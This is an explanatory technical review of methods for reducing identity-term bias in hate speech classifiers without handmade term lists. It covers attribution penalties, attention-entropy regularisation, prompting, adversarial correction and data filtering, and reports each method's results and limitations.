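Building a good term list takes work in every new language, and the list can still miss a group. To try to get around this, some researchers have a program look for the words to penalise while the classifier is training. Others try to stop the classifier from relying too heavily on any single word, so nobody has to name the words in advance.

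### Finding the words during training

*Dynamically Refined Regularization for Improving Cross-corpora Hate Speech Detection* (Bose, Aletras and colleagues, 2022) introduces Dynamic Model Refinement, a method for classifiers used on text from a different source than their training data. The method needs a sample of labelled texts from the new source, about 1,000 in the paper's experiments. The classifier's mistakes on this sample help identify words that it relies on too much.

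Training takes several epochs, or passes through the training data. After each epoch, a program draws up a new list:

1. It ranks the words in the training data by their average attribution, once for texts that the classifier labels hateful and once for texts that it labels harmless. It skips rare words and very common ones such as "the", and keeps the top 500 words of each ranking.
2. It runs the classifier on the sample and finds the harmless texts that the classifier flagged. From each of these texts, it takes the words with the highest attribution.
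3. It drops any word that also has a high attribution in a correctly flagged text, since that word may be a real sign of hate. It also drops any word outside the top 500 for hate.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for hateful texts that the classifier missed, this time comparing them with correctly passed texts and the top 500 words for harmlessness.
5. During the next epoch, it penalises the squared attributions of the remaining words, just as Kennedy and colleagues do for listed terms.

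Suppose a classifier flags the harmless post "A refugee family runs the bakery", mainly because of "refugee". The word goes on the list for the next epoch unless step 3 removes it, which happens if the classifier has also correctly flagged a post such as "Every refugee is a parasite" with "refugee" among its top words.

This filter is a serious weakness for identity terms, because a term that causes many false positives will often have a high attribution in correctly flagged posts too. The published lists seem to show this effect. Bose and colleagues cite "Women are goddesses" as a harmless sentence that a classifier flagged, but "women" isn't on any of the 12 lists they print.

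The program did find other gaps in Kennedy's and Dixon's lists, neither of which has "feminist", "migrants" or "refugee". Six of the 12 lists come from a classifier trained on HatEval, a set of tweets about women and immigrants, and refined for Dynamic, a set of texts that people wrote to trick a classifier. "Feminist" was on all six, and "females", "africans", "migrants", "indians" and "refugee" were each on at least one.

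The same six lists also contain "idiots", "vile", "boat", "flights" and "sheep". A penalty on "boat" probably does no harm, but one on "vile" could make the classifier miss abuse. A person could remove such words, but the method generates a new list after every epoch, with no review step.

Step 4 finds words that the classifier wrongly treats as signs of harmlessness. The other six lists come from a classifier trained on Waseem, an older set of tweets about racism and sexism. Most of its racist tweets had disappeared from Twitter by the time Bose and colleagues downloaded it, so in their copy, words about race occurred mainly in harmless tweets. "Chinese" was extracted after five of the six epochs. Someone writing a list by hand would probably not look for this kind of error.

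A small sample will also miss rare terms. If one post in 2,000 contains a word, a random sample of 1,000 posts has only a 39% chance of including it. Even then, the program can extract the word only if the classifier misclassifies that post.

### How much extraction improves on a ready-made list

Bose and colleagues trained classifiers on each of the three datasets and tested them on the other two, with five runs for each of the six pairs. BERT without mitigation had an average macro-F1 of 57.3. The SOC penalty lowered the average to 54.3 with Kennedy's full list and to 56.0 with terms chosen separately for each training set.

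They also tried three other attribution methods. Scaled attention multiplies each attention weight by how sensitive the prediction is to that weight. The other two are integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which both compare a text with an uninformative baseline. The ready-made list in this table has 67 terms, taken from Kennedy and colleagues and from Liu and Avci.

| Words penalised | Scaled attention | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT |
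|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made list | 58.8 | 57.6 | 57.6 |
| Extracted words | 58.7 | 58.9 | 58.4 |
| Both | 59.0 | 59.0 | 58.8 |

With scaled attention, adding extracted words to the ready-made list raised macro-F1 by only 0.2 points. The spread between runs suggests that chance would typically shift this difference by about half a point. With integrated gradients, the gain was 1.4 points, but about four fifths of it came from a single pair of datasets.

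The gap between the two kinds of penalty was larger with ready-made lists, at 54.3 for SOC and 58.8 for scaled attention. The attribution method may therefore matter more than the source of the words, but the comparison is imperfect because the SOC list was shorter and Bose and colleagues ran SOC with its original code.

None of these figures measures identity-term bias. Macro-F1 would rise if a classifier caught more hate, even if it still flagged every harmless mention of Muslims. Bose and colleagues show that extraction can help a classifier adapt to a new source, but they report no false positive rates for particular groups, so their results don't show whether it also makes the classifier fairer.

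Adaptation with extracted words also lowered average macro-F1 on test data from the original source, from 71.3 to between 68.2 and 69.4. Part of this drop was deliberate, because the researchers chose the settings that worked best on the new source.

Unlabelled posts from the new source can also help. When Bose and colleagues first trained BERT to predict hidden words in such posts, average macro-F1 was 58.1 without a penalty and 60.8 with one based on extracted words and DeepLIFT. A site with a large archive could do the same with little human labour, although it would still have to label the sample.

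### Rewarding attention to the whole sentence

EAR, the list-free method from Attanasio and colleagues, doesn't need a sample from the new source either. It changes how BERT combines words.

Each of BERT's 12 layers gives every word a new representation by mixing the representations of all the words in the sentence, including its own. Attention weights, which add up to 1 for each word, set the proportions. If the new representation of "girl" comes almost entirely from "girl" itself, the classifier is treating the word much the same in every sentence. Attanasio and colleagues see this as a sign that the model has overfitted to the word.

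They measure how widely a word's attention is spread with entropy:

H = −Σ aⱼ ln aⱼ

Here aⱼ is the weight that the word gives to the j-th word of the sentence. In a sentence of four words, the weights 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 have an entropy of 0.17. Equal weights of 0.25 have the maximum entropy, 1.39.

Before calculating the entropy, however, Attanasio and colleagues average BERT's parallel sets of attention weights and then apply a function called softmax, which replaces each weight a with eᵃ and divides the results by their sum. This turns the uneven weights above into about 0.47, 0.18, 0.18 and 0.18, raising their entropy from 0.17 to 1.28. The entropy of the equal weights stays at 1.39, so the two cases are now much closer together.

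EAR averages the entropy over all the words in a text to get one value per layer, Hₗ, and trains the model to minimise

loss = classification loss − α Σ Hₗ

The sum runs over the 12 layers, and Attanasio and colleagues set α to 0.01. Because of the extra softmax, the reward for spreading attention is tiny. Going from completely concentrated to completely even attention in every layer would lower the loss by 0.014 for a four-word text and by 0.004 for a 30-word text. For comparison, a prediction that gives both classes equal probability has a classification loss of 0.69. The reward probably matters most late in training, when the classification loss is close to zero and even a small term can influence what the model learns.

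EAR doesn't directly limit how much a word affects the final score. A model can spread its attention evenly and still treat "gay" as evidence of abuse. EAR encourages the model to use more context, but what it learns from that context depends on the training data.

### EAR's results

This table compares EAR's scores with those of unmitigated BERT and of SOC with Kennedy's full list, on the English misogyny tweets and on MLMA, the set of tweets about many groups.

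| Score (%) | Misogyny: BERT | Misogyny: SOC | Misogyny: EAR | MLMA: BERT | MLMA: SOC | MLMA: EAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC, templates | 70.97 | 78.11 | 80.08 | 69.38 | 56.15 | 74.31 |
| BPSN AUC, templates | 66.62 | 76.60 | 75.18 | 67.12 | 55.58 | 71.25 |
| Weighted F1, templates | 58.19 | 51.88 | 62.59 | 50.24 | 33.79 | 40.09 |
| Weighted F1, real tweets | 69.60 | 57.39 | 70.90 | 64.70 | 76.49 | 83.05 |

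On the misogyny test, EAR ranked the template sentences about as well as SOC and far better than unmitigated BERT, without SOC's loss of accuracy on real tweets. EAR improved subgroup AUC for each of the 12 words for women, only two of which were on SOC's list. This is good evidence that a method without a list can avoid the gaps a list leaves.

However, the improvement doesn't seem to have reduced false positives at the default threshold. The two F1 scores for the templates (weighted F1 and F1 for hateful texts) suggest that unmitigated BERT flagged roughly 75% of the hateful sentences and 56% of the harmless sentences about women. With EAR, it flagged roughly 86% and 57%. With a higher threshold, EAR's better ranking could produce fewer false positives.

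The same calculation gives a worse result on MLMA. Unmitigated BERT flagged about 26% of the harmless template sentences, and the model with EAR flagged about 93%. A model that flagged every tweet would score about 83% on the real tweets, which makes the high score there less impressive. EAR improved the ranking here too, but a site that deleted everything the model flagged at its default threshold would remove nearly every harmless sentence of this kind.

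It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from the entropy reward and how much from EAR's different training schedule. Attanasio and colleagues could have separated the two effects by training BERT for the same 20 epochs with α set to zero.

Entropy can also show which words a model has overfitted. Attanasio and colleagues ran the training tweets through BERT models fine-tuned without EAR, averaged the entropy for each word, and listed the words with the lowest averages, leaving out those that occurred in 1% of the tweets or fewer. The ten words for the misogyny tweets included "girls", "stupid", "shut" and "trying", along with several sexual insults. The words for MLMA were mostly slurs, plus "shut" and "okay".

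"Girls" is the only ordinary identity term on the misogyny list, and none of Kennedy's terms are on either list. A developer who penalised these words would mostly be penalising insults. Attanasio and colleagues warn against treating the words as a complete list or building a model on them alone. They recommend using the words as a starting point for finding problems in the data.

### A less favourable retest

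Wang and colleagues later compared attribution penalties with established methods, including EAR, which they called "attention entropy". They tested BERT and RoBERTa, training each model either on one kind of bias at a time or on race, gender and religion together. This gives 12 cases for each dataset.

Wang and colleagues found that EAR lowered individual unfairness in only two of 12 cases on Civil Comments. In one of those two, the scores with and without EAR are the same to two decimal places. On the Jigsaw dataset, EAR lowered it in 50% of cases.

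EAR did better on some other measures. For BERT on Civil Comments, it narrowed the gaps between groups in accuracy and false negative rates for gender and religion, but widened both gaps for race.

These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, since a model can get better at ranking template sentences without becoming less sensitive to a change of group. Wang and colleagues also trained their models for five epochs instead of 20, which may have been too few for such a small reward to have an effect. Still, developers have little reason to expect EAR to keep predictions the same whichever group a comment mentions.

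Swapping groups in the training data lowered individual unfairness in all 24 cases across the two datasets. For BERT on Civil Comments, the drop was much smaller for gender (from 0.66 to 0.50 points) and religion (from 1.27 to 0.90) than for race. Accuracy fell by 1.1 to 1.6 points. Swapping was the most reliable alternative to an attribution penalty on this measure, but it also depends on a list of identity terms.

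### Naming the kind of bias in a prompt

Operators of prompted language models can try to reduce bias with an instruction that names a kind of bias but no identity terms. Wang and colleagues first asked several models whether a comment was toxic, without mentioning bias. They then added a sentence telling the model not to rely on stereotypes or biases about race, gender or religion, depending on the comments.

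The table compares a fine-tuned BERT with Qwen3-4B, a small open model from 2025, on Civil Comments. Accuracy is in per cent, and individual unfairness (IU) is in points.

| Model | Race: accuracy | Race: IU | Gender: accuracy | Gender: IU | Religion: accuracy | Religion: IU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BERT, no debiasing | 78.38 | 3.17 | 88.05 | 0.66 | 85.93 | 1.27 |
| Qwen3-4B, plain prompt | 69.55 | 2.55 | 79.75 | 2.41 | 77.50 | 3.32 |
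| Qwen3-4B, told not to use stereotypes | 70.40 | 2.02 | 79.77 | 1.83 | 80.47 | 1.71 |
| Qwen3-4B, told to imagine a world without bias | 71.23 | 2.98 | 80.40 | 3.16 | 80.83 | 2.20 |

A one-sentence instruction not to use stereotypes lowered individual unfairness for all three kinds of bias without reducing accuracy. It also lowered this unfairness for the two other language models and on the Jigsaw data, 18 cases in all. For Qwen3-4B, it also reduced the gap in false positive rates between religions from 21.07 to 4.67 points.

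The wording of the prompt matters, however. Asking Qwen3-4B to imagine a world with no bias increased individual unfairness for race and gender. Adding labelled examples for each group to the plain prompt also increased it. An operator therefore has to test the exact prompt the site will use.

Even with the better instruction, Qwen3-4B was five to eight points less accurate than BERT. It was also less fair on gender and religion than a BERT model with no debiasing. BERT had the advantage of training on thousands of comments from the same dataset, so the comparison mainly applies to sites that have their own labelled data.

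A larger model isn't always more accurate or fairer. With the plain prompt, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 was less accurate than the 4-billion version and had higher individual unfairness for all three kinds of bias. But *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities* (2024) reports less identity bias in the larger of two versions of Llama Guard 3, Meta's language model for detecting harmful content.

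Newer models make far fewer mistakes on simple test sentences, but some still treat groups differently. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four prompted models on HateCheck, the English original of Multilingual HateCheck, in September 2026. The models were DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful and on harmless cases, was between 95.3% and 96.6%. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen some of its sentences in training.

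To isolate the effect of the group, Wang and Song used 421 templates that HateCheck fills with the same seven groups. For each group they calculated

excess error = error rate for the group − average error rate for the other six groups

Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful statements about women (9.2%), compared with about 0.9% of the same statements about other groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. For DeepSeek the gap was 4.4 points. Hy4 also missed more hate against immigrants, by 2.9 points.

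The models' explanations suggest why. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, its explanations called the statement personal dislike or denied that it targeted a group, yet cited protected status for at least one other group in the same template. A phrase of the form "women like you" counted as a remark about one person, while "trans people like you" counted as an attack on a group. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but these explanations differ between groups in the same way as the verdicts.

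Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition lists sex as a protected characteristic, but the gap for women remained. It doesn't mention immigrants, and one of the models then missed more hate against them. Leaving a group out of a definition can therefore make the results for that group worse, just as leaving it out of a term list can.

When harmless statements differed only in the group they named, the differences between groups largely disappeared. Most of the apparent bias came from reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for some groups and not for others. On these short sentences, the models now rarely flag "gay" or "Muslim" more often than other identity terms. The test doesn't show whether the same is true of longer, messier posts.

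### Other methods, and which need identity labels

Several other methods avoid penalising individual words, but most still need to know which training texts mention a group.

Chuang, Gao and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Biases in Toxic Language Detection through Invariant Rationalization*, trained one network to choose which words of a tweet to keep and two others to predict toxicity from those words. One predictor also receives a label for the kind of tweet, such as whether it contains an identity term or a swear word. If this label improves its predictions, then what the chosen words indicate about toxicity must depend on the kind of tweet. The first network then has to choose words that predict toxicity equally well for every kind.

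The method still depends on a list, because its labels come from a handmade word bank. On tweets with ordinary identity terms, the false positive rate fell from 8.4% to 3.4%, but the model also missed more toxic tweets, and F1 fell from 90.1 to 85.5.

Chuang and colleagues also trained a version with labels for dialect instead of identity terms and swear words. It had the same false positive rate of 3.4% on tweets with identity terms. The benefit may therefore come mostly from making predictions with fewer words rather than from the identity labels. Deleting every word in the word bank raised the false positive rate to 18.3%. Chuang and colleagues suspect that the word bank is incomplete and that the remaining words still carry the bias.

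Schäfer, Heid and Klinger (2024), in *Hierarchical Adversarial Correction to Mitigate Identity Term Bias in Toxicity Detection*, added classifiers that use BERT's internal representation to predict which group a comment mentions. Training adjusts BERT to make these predictions less accurate while keeping toxicity predictions accurate. The aim is to remove information about the specific group, such as "Muslim", but keep the information that the comment mentions some group.

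This method needs no term list, but annotators have to label each training comment for 24 identities. Most datasets lack such labels, though Civil Comments has them. Overall F1 stayed at 0.63 or 0.64, the same or nearly the same as without correction.

To see whether the correction carries over to new groups, Schäfer and colleagues removed all comments about religion from the training data and tested the models on comments about religion. F1 rose from 0.57 to 0.59 at best. They ran each model only once, so chance could easily explain such a small gain.

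Schäfer and colleagues also tried extracting terms automatically. Their program masked the 751 words that had a strong statistical association with one of the 24 labels. For "Muslim", it correctly found "islam" and "mosque", but also "world" and "europe". F1 fell from 0.64 to 0.55. They skipped a step from the original version of this approach, in which people reviewed the candidate words before masking.

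**Data filtering.** Developers can also remove training examples that teach the model shortcuts, and they don't need identity labels to do it. *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection* (2021) compares several ways of cutting a set of 86,000 tweets to a third of its size. One, AFLite, discards tweets that very simple classifiers get right. Another, DataMaps, tracks how confident a model is about each tweet during training and sorts the tweets into easy, ambiguous and hard.

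| Training tweets | False positive rate on tweets with identity terms | F1 on those tweets | F1 on all tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10.2% | 89.8 | 92.3 |
| Random third | 9.3% | 89.5 | 92.2 |
| AFLite | 11.3% | 90.2 | 91.9 |
| DataMaps, ambiguous | 7.4% | 89.2 | 92.5 |
| DataMaps, hard | 6.3% | 89.5 | 92.6 |
| DataMaps, easy | 5.9% | 86.8 | 91.9 |

Training on the hard tweets reduced false positives by more than a third and left F1 almost unchanged, which makes it one of the more attractive options for a developer with no list and no identity labels. For swear words, however, the false positive rate fell only from 64.7% to 62.0%. No method was best for every kind of word.

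Identity terms were more closely associated with toxicity in the easy tweets than in the full set, yet the model trained on the easy tweets had the lowest false positive rate. Researchers therefore have to test the trained model rather than judge a filtering method by how balanced its data look.

### Checking a model that had no term list

All the researchers who measured bias in these experiments had to choose which groups or words to test:

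| Method | What someone has to supply for training | How researchers checked for bias |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Model Refinement | About 1,000 labelled texts from the new source | Not measured |
| EAR | Nothing beyond ordinary labelled data | Templates with 12, 18 or 50 terms; later a swap test |
| Swapping groups | Identity terms and their counterparts | Swap test |
| Instruction in a prompt | The kind of bias | Swap test |
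| Invariant rationales | Labels from a word bank | The same word bank |
| Adversarial correction | 24 identity labels for each text | The same 24 labels |
| Data filtering | Nothing beyond ordinary labelled data | 26 search patterns for identity terms |

The data filtering experiment uses 26 patterns that cover ordinary mentions of minority groups. These patterns can miss a group, as any test list can, so training without a term list removes only one source of gaps.

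Asking a language model to look for bias is not yet a good substitute for a test list. Wang and colleagues had Qwen3-4B make 4,000 predictions on comments about race, then asked it whether stereotypes had influenced each prediction. The output was "yes" for only 86, and these had lower individual unfairness than the rest (0.065 points against 2.59).

A much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did better at judging the same predictions. The 399 it picked out had an average individual unfairness of 4.42, compared with 2.35 for the others. Sorting the predictions by the attribution of their identity terms worked best. The half with the highest attributions averaged 5.02 and the other half 0.09. But someone has to specify which words are identity terms before those attributions can be calculated.

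A test list is easier to maintain than a term list, because a developer can add a forgotten word and rescore the templates without retraining the model. But if the new word causes false positives, EAR and data filtering offer no direct way to correct them, so the developer has to collect harmless examples of the word, or put it on a term list and train with a penalty.
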